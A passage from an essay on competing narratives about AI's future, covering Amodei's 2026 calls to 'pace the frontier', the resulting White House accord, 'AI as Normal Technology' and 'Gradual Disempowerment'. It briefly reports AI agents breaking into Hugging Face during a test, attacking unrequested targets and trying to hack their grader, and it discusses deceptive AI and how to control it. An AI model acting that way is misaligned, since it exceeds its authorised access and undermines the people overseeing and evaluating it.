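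| Essay | The ending to work towards | Main actors | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | Most diseases defeated, democracies on top | A coalition of democracies and its rivals | Secure chips, build fast and block rivals |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | Humanity survives the arrival of powerful AI | Governments, AI companies and the AI itself | Tell the truth about the danger |
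| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) | Safety work keeps up with AI's abilities | Competing companies, then governments | Let outside evaluators into the companies |

In January Amodei wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable", but eight months later he wrote that "we must slow". The January essay had left open such a change by allowing for much more significant action if there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, whereas British officials never set themselves a similar test for Iraq's weapons.

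But in January he had argued against slowing down because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies slowed, not because evidence was lacking, and nothing that happened over the summer made China easier to restrain. In September he answered that American companies could slow down together without losing their country's lead. He hoped for an extra year or two before AI became critically capable. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of a later essay, he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A two-year slowdown would use up that lead unless China slowed as well, whether by agreement, for lack of chips, or because Chinese companies had been learning from American models and had less to copy.

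Amodei also had to explain why he was proposing a slowdown only now, since campaigners had asked for a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, whereas current ones can deceive, cheat and hack. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he wanted companies to do with the time, including operating more carefully, improving testing, and researching ways to see what happens inside a model.

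### The employees' letter

Amodei took the phrase in his title from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies had published on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the number later passed 1,300. Nearly a quarter of the signers were anonymous in the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*.

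Amodei and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, signed. Fortune (2026) also names the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask anybody to slow down. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in a blog post by Reece, 2026). Both people who wanted an immediate slowdown and people who doubted that one would ever be necessary could sign this.

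The letter's wording was loose enough for OpenAI to endorse it as a company while saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to the statement Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Employees signed the letter, but it was partly the work of their employers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

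Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signers turned to the government. They accepted that no company could slow down alone without losing customers and staff to the others. The companies can't easily agree to slow down together either. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree about their output.

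The signers' employers disagreed about much else. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic was missing from another open letter that month, which defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic published its own position instead, and Amodei warned of misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks. The disagreement matters for pacing AI development because nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

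IFP, a Washington think tank, later turned the letter's request into detailed recommendations. One was for the United States to use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways to check that both sides follow them.

### Agreement and commitment

In September, Amodei proposed giving evaluators from outside groups such as METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, the same access as employees all year round. They would check that a company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.

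Amodei put this step first because any later agreement depends on it. Suppose two companies promise to train no larger model before June. If neither can see inside the other, each has to guess whether its rival is keeping the promise, and a company that guesses wrong falls behind. Trusted outsiders inside both companies can check whether each is keeping its promise.

The Anthropic CEO's rivals reacted within days. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* report what they said.

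| Who | Response | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Wrote the essay | Embedded evaluators, whatever others did |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None specified |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Expressed support | None specified |

Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, because a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, whether or not anyone can buy it.

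### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). He tells the story of AI as a race with China. Altman joked in reply that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The joke was shrewd because Amodei's story gave company executives the first move and offered the president no part that he would obviously want to play.

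Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because Meta had held back its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In this account, a careful company can look after its own products without an industry agreement. This reasonably addresses the fear that a company will release a bad model, but it does little to address the fear that a cautious company will lose to a reckless one, a problem that Meta's own chief scientist had signed a letter about.

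Chinese state media were hostile too. Alberto quotes the Global Times, which called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. Amodei had made this reading easy. In January he had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and he still wanted to withhold the chips while asking for cooperation. Churchill could embrace the Soviet Union in 1941 because it and Britain were by then both fighting Germany. To cooperate, Washington and Beijing would similarly have to regard uncontrolled AI as a common enemy, and it isn't clear that either does.

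### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

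In Freedman's account, allies need only a coincidence of interest, and Trump, Zuckerberg and Anthropic had one on this narrow point. Trump could show concern about safety without regulating anybody, Zuckerberg could sign without delaying anything, and Anthropic got wider support for outside scrutiny. Amodei (2026) later said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. However, an auditor may be much weaker than an embedded evaluator if it sees only what the company chooses to show it. The purpose of Amodei's plan was to limit how fast companies build, and controls, audits and committees do not do that.

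### Incidents and expected rules

The companies might have moved this way even if Amodei had written nothing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system grading them.

6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that OpenAI had disclosed the break-in only the week before the employees' letter appeared. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August, nearly a month before Amodei's essay, that it had paused some training for two weeks. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers called the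 summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all". Amodei mentioned similar but less severe incidents at his own company.

The incidents can't explain all of the agreement, because some of it came first. On 16 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published similar proposals within five weeks. Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. The break-in seems to better explain why people who already wanted testing began to talk about the speed of AI development.

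The break-in also had more than one possible meaning, as the invasion of South Korea did in 1950. Alberto points out that the year's hacks might have come from uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence. If OpenAI had just been careless, it needed better security. Amodei argued that this was the wrong lesson and that every company should act as if the break-in had happened to it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The break-in gave people a reason to act, and his account made slowing the whole industry look like the right response.

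Companies also had reason to expect rules whatever they said. Washington had intervened twice in the same five weeks to restrict or delay access to leading models. In June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security without further explanation. A company in that position might prefer written rules with a clear procedure, and Amodei had asked for some that month. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. According to The Decoder, he wanted a government agency that could block unsafe models much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

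### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the six-week delay "very substantial". If the leading American companies are about three months apart, six weeks is half of the leader's advantage. Smaller-scale research continued, which recovers some of the lost time. Anthropic said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not good enough by January.

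The company also began testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its staff may use the model for safety work but not for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days and lets a regulator extend it.

The purpose is to stop recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds the next with no human involvement, from running faster than people can follow. Suppose each model has to help build its successor, and that building one eventually takes almost no time. The wait then sets the maximum number of generations in a year:

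Generations per year ≤ 365 ÷ waiting period in days

A wait of 14 days allows up to 26 generations a year, 60 days allows 6, and 90 days allows 4. While a new model still takes months to build, a 14-day wait makes little difference, so Anthropic's rule is mainly practice. A longer wait would matter much more, but a company that accepted one alone would put itself at a disadvantage. A regulator would also have to decide how big an improvement triggers the wait, or companies could advance in small steps below the threshold.

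Amodei's alliance had held up better on inspection than on slowing development. He reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, but according to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different idea. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes it as a flexible limit on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. It would take different laws to limit how quickly models improve and how capable they become, so Anthropic and OpenAI no longer had the same next step after bringing in evaluators.

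Others thought the plan far too weak. Representative Greg Casar says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban it. Amodei still considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable".

### Who gains from a slowdown

People often ask what a company stands to gain when it calls for rules. Quartz wrote that the January essay read partly as "a positioning statement". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. A slowdown is easiest for the company in the lead. Karpf's main question was why anyone should let the industry police itself.

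The share sale on 19 November, which UA.News calls the largest in history, raised $81.3 billion. The second pacing essay came out eleven days later. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a small AI video company, complained that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asked who would oversee the officials with the power to switch AI off.

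Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market, and thinks he feels obliged to describe what he believes is coming. Sincerity is hard to judge from outside, and a sincere proposal can still be profitable, so the details of the proposal are more useful evidence. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can in many areas exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have followed the rules. A company looking for protection would normally ask for a single national law that overrides the states and shields anyone who complies with it.

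His rules would also cover only companies at or near the frontier. This would exempt the smallest newcomers, but it does not fully answer Le Pogam's objection, because a successful newcomer would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leading companies.

The cost of the delay is harder to assess. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not think a six-week delay would hurt the company much. But the same essay described how Anthropic was using Claude to replace software it had bought from other companies, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Investors may have cared more about that than about the delay.

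Amodei's broader defence is that a successful company can lead its rivals to behave better, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, the employees who signed the July letter have more influence than their number alone would give them, because every company wants to hire them.

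Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His stronger objection is that a company that has to lead to set an example also speeds up the companies behind it. He adds that Anthropic only sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing. January will be a useful test, because if Anthropic's safety work is behind schedule and a rival has just released a much stronger model, the company will have to choose between waiting as it promised and keeping up with its rivals.

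## AI as Normal Technology and other accounts without a decisive moment

AI 2027, Aschenbrenner's essays and Amodei's essays lead up to a choice that somebody must make soon. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, expect no such moment. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, less than two weeks after AI 2027 appeared. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything over several decades while people stayed in charge. They offer "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

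### Why the effects would be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which firms, habits and laws change to make use of it. Faster invention does little to speed up the other stages.

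"AI as Normal Technology" describes a tool made by the health-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was partly detecting cases doctors had already spotted. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

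People may use AI for only a small share of their work even where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125). Similarly, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their factories around production lines.

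Narayanan and Kapoor think all this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Many of the limits on an AI system's power come from drug trials, contracts, regulations and other people's habits, which a better algorithm can't remove. This argument is stronger for medicine than for AI research, where a company can try a new algorithm on its own computers without asking anybody. Most of AI 2027's takeoff happens inside one company for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to doubt a sudden leap in AI research, such as researchers' tendency to crowd around fashionable ideas, but they develop these much less than their case about the wider economy.

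### Control by ordinary means

People who expect superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could stop a very capable AI from gaining power, so they focus on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep growing, but they think people can keep AI from gaining that power. They propose methods from ordinary engineering, including audits, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit, and "least privilege", the rule that a program should have access only to what it needs for its task.

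"AI as Normal Technology" argues that requiring a person to approve every decision is unlikely to work well, because either the reviewer approves decisions without scrutinizing them or the reviewed system loses out to a competitor that has no reviewer.

In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly might steal them from the shop, and its owner would switch it off long before giving it a factory to run. Their reply works if behaviour in small trials predicts later behaviour. A deceptive AI would behave well in the trials, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as an engineering problem to solve during development. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes six of their claims, including that control without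 alignment is enough.

Alexander also objects to their category of "speculative risk", meaning a risk that may turn out to be exactly zero once researchers know more. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in this category and give it low priority. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison partly weakens their argument, since a government facing a 2% chance of an impact would be wise to start preparing while astronomers kept measuring.

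"AI as Normal Technology" also rejects basing policy on the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a licensing scheme would cost $100 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. If the risk is 1%, the scheme is worth $500 billion (0.01 × 0.5 × $100 trillion), and if the risk is 0.01%, it is worth $5 billion. Experts' estimates often differ by this much, so the result mostly depends on whose estimate is used. But a government that decides against licensing is also making a bet about the risk, even if it never states a probability.

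### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and to reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting powerful AI to a few actors. They accept that the two approaches conflict.

| Question | If AI is normal technology | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Who should have powerful models? | Many companies, and anyone defending a system | A few developers that governments can watch |
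| Should developers publish model weights? | Generally yes, with some caution | No, because nobody can recall them |
| Who should regulate? | Several bodies, each in its own field | One central authority |
| Where should the defences be? | In hospitals, power grids, email systems and DNA suppliers | In the models and the companies that build them |

If only three companies make capable models, thousands of products will share the same weaknesses. Computer worms spread quickly in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many machines ran Windows. But if thousands of people have capable models, nobody can switch them all off. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise on these points would work, so they look for measures that help in either case, such as early-warning systems, accident reporting and whistleblower protection.

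"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that ordinary regulation will deal with races between companies. Cruise, a self-driving car company, deployed more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and shut down. The paper also sees no strong reason for countries to race towards unsafe products. States competed to build nuclear weapons, but not to build unsafe nuclear power stations, because an accident would mostly harm their own citizens. This is a good argument about products, but the paper deliberately leaves out military AI, and a military contest is what Aschenbrenner and the advocates of deterrence fear most.

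### What the authors have conceded since

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. If they were wrong, they would probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly, because each worldview is coherent. When the AI 2027 team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. Asked about 2035 or 2045, they declined to write a scenario, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other worldview.

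They had some evidence for their caution. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was remarkably accurate about the technology, but he conceded to one of them that his predictions about its social effects did not even get the direction right.

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree on more than their titles suggest. In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. That November, Asterisk published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini organised and first drafted. It defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology before that point. They also agree that the world in early 2029 will probably look basically as it does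 today, and that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research would be dangerous.

The statement contains the clearest test of the normal view. The view's proponents accept that it will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

AI has improved quickly since then. The joint statement said that AI might match human experts on existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one using features designed by OpenAI. These scores are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they never thought that a high score would make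 a job easy to automate. Evidence on software supports them. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

Persuasion is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This does not strictly contradict the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly. But they had also said that AI would far surpass people in relatively few real-world mental tasks, and this result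 makes that claim look less safe.

The break-in at Hugging Face also challenges the claim in "AI as Normal Technology" that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, not developing it, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. The paper's remedies still look sensible, because agents with access only to what they needed should have had no route into another company's computers. But OpenAI failed to apply those remedies despite strong commercial reasons to do so, and the paper expected market forces to do much to get companies to apply them.

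In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought it too dangerous to treat as normal. The two authors replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that their arguments about jobs and about misuse are separate, because a criminal can use AI to attack a company without first reorganising one. They accepted that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk, and that restricting access to a new model might help for a short time.

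"AI as Normal Technology" rejects restricting access to models as the main defence. It estimates that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so holding a model back gains only a few months. It also points to vulnerability-finding tools, which had been superhuman for years and were freely available, yet came to be used mainly for defence. That precedent is encouraging, but less reassuring for a small hospital with nobody to run the tools.

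### The slow story that ends badly

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes a scenario that also has no single turning point. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came with them, possibly for good.

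Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 60 of them from wages. A month-long general strike costs it 5 units, so it has a reason to negotiate. If AI later does most of the work and wages supply only 6 units, the same strike costs half a unit, and the government can wait. Citizens can still vote, but the owners of AI systems have more money to influence voters, politicians have less to fear from disappointing them, and each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

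Nobody has to intend this. A company that keeps people in its important decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that does the same may fall behind its rivals. The AI systems don't have to disobey anyone either, so making each one do what its owner wants would not solve the problem. Kulveit and his colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have and strengthening the institutions that give people that influence, but they admit that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping the process.

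Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy. They compare their emphasis to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as an AI takeover, and accumulative risks, which build up gradually. But they think the gradual harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

The central disagreement is whether institutions will keep needing people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it, as factory workers moved from lifting things to monitoring machines. Firms will pay for this, they say, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. But avoiding those mistakes might take very few supervisors, and employing them would not preserve anyone else's influence. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a firm with a human reviewer loses to a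 competitor without one, and the same could be true of supervisors.

The economic figures can't yet distinguish between the two accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Thompson cites average growth and unemployment below 5%, but *Gradual Disempowerment* does not require a crisis by 2026. A steady fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages would be more informative.

### Gathering support without a climax

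Freedman's comparison of strategy to a soap opera supports accounts of AI without a decisive moment, since politics rarely comes to a definite end. These accounts fit less well with his view that a strategic narrative has to lead its audience towards an action, because someone who hears that AI will change society over several decades may reasonably conclude that there is no hurry.

But *AI as Normal Technology* did attract attention, and its authors call it the most influential thing either of them has done. Within a month in 2025, three opinion pieces in the New York Times discussed it at length, and The Economist and The New Yorker also covered it. Narayanan presented it at a World Bank conference. The authors credit some of this to luck, because the essay appeared just after AI 2027. The New Yorker discussed the two together, and the contrast with a more dramatic story probably made the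 essay easier to notice.

Interest also rose after GPT-5 disappointed many people, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange, since they had never claimed that capabilities would stop improving. A coalition can grow out of such a misunderstanding, because people can use the phrase without sharing a programme. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, called the title a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" and expected it to cause constructive misinterpretation. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025) uses the label to argue for public research money and for attention to the cloud market, about two-thirds of which belongs to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Company strategists told Narayanan and Kapoor that the essay backed up what the strategists had already seen at work.

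The best example of sceptics acting together came in 2024, before the essay was written. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people who doubted catastrophic risk came together during the fight over California's AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed that September. They included self-interested companies and scholars who thought the state was overstepping its authority. The bill gave them an opponent and a date, which their view of technology did not.

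There is little evidence of influence on policy. In their reply to Thompson, the authors said they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 was a partial step towards audits. It came only after a frightening break-in and Amodei's call for a slowdown, although experts had reached agreement the previous November.

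Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the preference for restrictions over resilience to how government works. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and schools to repair their systems, whereas restricting an AI company may take one presidential order. They also call restrictions "morally satisfying" because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Their explanation also fits Freedman's view of what makes a story persuasive, since a president acting against a dangerous company makes a better plot than a town hall updating its software.

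*Gradual Disempowerment* is harder to build support for, because the danger it describes comes from millions of reasonable decisions. A union defending jobs, a party worried about campaign money and a regulator investigating a monopoly could each use part of its argument. But none of them would need the claim that humanity might permanently lose control, so none has much reason to repeat it.

### Whether dramatic stories treat the future as fixed

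Some scholars object to dramatic AI stories because they make one path look inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examined what researchers call sociotechnical imaginaries, shared visions of the future that shape what institutions do. They chose one text from each of three camps:

- *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity.
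- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, celebrates faster technological progress.
- The research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) concentrates on the harm technology does to marginalised communities.

They compared the MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR texts by the future each describes, whom it favours, the purpose it gives science, and how much room it leaves for human choice. They concluded that all three treat the future as largely settled unless people adopt the writer's remedy. MIRI's remedy is an international "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is a redistribution of power over research.

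Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's story fatalistic, though they grant that it leaves a narrow window for action. This stretches the word, because a warning presupposes choice. A doctor who tells a smoker that he will die unless he stops is not a fatalist, and proposing an off switch assumes that someone can use it. It would be fairer to say that the story reduces many choices to two, as AI 2027 does by making the future depend on a single vote. That narrowing may still be justified if the danger is real and urgent, because other choices can then wait.

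Three manifestos are also a small sample, and writers of manifestos tend to present their own remedy as the only one. Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the same fixed thinking in government policy and find it almost everywhere. They count the European Union's AI Act as deterministic because it sorts systems into categories of risk in advance, but that standard seems too broad, since it would also cover a fire code. They also find that Britain's AI Security Institute studies loss of control alongside bias and misuse, which suggests that stories about catastrophe have not narrowed its agenda.

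They cite stronger evidence from Bareis and Katzenbach, who studied official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany in 2022. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. This language came from policymakers, and a minister who calls a technology inevitable is no longer asking whether to adopt it. The study covered national ambitions, though, not warnings about extinction.

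A related complaint, made by Rehak (2025) in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, is that describing AI as an agent draws attention away from the responsibility of the organisations that build and use it. Some of his technical claims have aged badly, such as that all existing systems are narrow tools for one kind of task, but his point about responsibility does not depend on them. For example, a reader discussing what the agents wanted in the Hugging Face break-in could forget to ask who had connected them to the internet.

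A calm story can also narrow debate. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism and say that people could choose very different futures. But they decline to plan beyond the world they describe, arguing that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers. Alexander lists this reluctance to prepare for distant risks among his objections. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that the speed of change is the wrong question, since AI could arrive slowly in the labour market and still alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

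We do not yet know whether any of these stories has narrowed what officials consider. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. The evidence about the public is somewhat reassuring, since participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments went on worrying about present harms after reading about catastrophe. To study officials, a researcher could compare the options in early drafts of a policy with those in the final version, and ask who removed the missing ones and why.

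## Scenarios that may change the future they describe

A prediction about people can change what they do, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) used this contrast to explain how a false belief can become true. In his invented example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank can't pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed.

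### Bank runs and warnings

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He added that the prophet will then cite what happened as proof that he was right from the start. Most people now use the phrase more loosely, for any prediction that comes true because people act on it.

Even well-informed savers can have reason to join a bank run. Suppose a bank owes its savers £100 million, and has £30 million in cash and £90 million in sound loans, which it can sell in a hurry for only half their value. If savers withdraw £40 million, the bank pays out its cash and sells £20 million of loans to raise the remaining £10 million. It still has £70 million in loans against £60 million owed. If they withdraw £60 million, it has to sell £60 million of loans, which leaves £30 million against £40 million owed, and it fails.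 The bank fails whenever withdrawals exceed £50 million, so a saver who knows that every loan is good should still withdraw her money if she expects more than half the money to leave.

Merton thought that wars could start in a similar way. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "defensive" moves with its own, and the growing stockpiles help bring about the war. People who worry that talk of an AI race with China could start such a race have the same mechanism in mind.

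In a footnote, Merton used the name "suicidal prophecy" for the opposite case, a prediction that fails because people act on it. People now usually call it self-defeating. A radio station that forecasts a huge traffic jam on the coast road may persuade so many drivers to stay at home that the road is clear. Anyone who writes a warning hopes for this result, but it is hard to prove afterwards. Suppose an author says that a country has a 30% chance of being attacked within ten years, and that better defences would cut this to 3%. A sceptic says that the chance was always 3%. If the country builds the defences and nobody attacks, ten years of peace can't show who was right, because both gave that outcome a 97% chance. The enemy's archives might, if they contained a plan of attack that its generals dropped when they saw the new defences.

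A story changes the future it describes only if it changes what people believe, the belief changes what they do, and their actions change the outcome. Merton had good evidence of all three steps in one case. White trade unionists in America kept Black workers out of their unions because they thought of them as strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, many of those workers had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. Few stories about the future can be tested with such a clear comparison.

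### The Battle of Dorking

In May 1871, a few months after Prussia and its German allies had defeated France, Blackwood's Magazine published an anonymous story, "The Battle of Dorking". Its author, George Chesney, was an army engineer. Clarke (1997) records in *Before and After The Battle of Dorking* that Chesney had written to the publisher that February, proposing a tale of a successful invasion as a way of "bringing home to the country the necessity for a thorough reorganisation" of its defences.

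The narrator, an old man, tells his grandchildren about events fifty years earlier. A government much like William Gladstone's Liberal one has cut spending on the army. With most of the fleet far away, the Germans disable the rest and land in Sussex. Half-trained volunteers try to hold the hills at Dorking, south of London, but the line breaks. The enemy takes Woolwich, the country's only arsenal, and the war is over. Britain loses its empire, and its people pay taxes to Germany.

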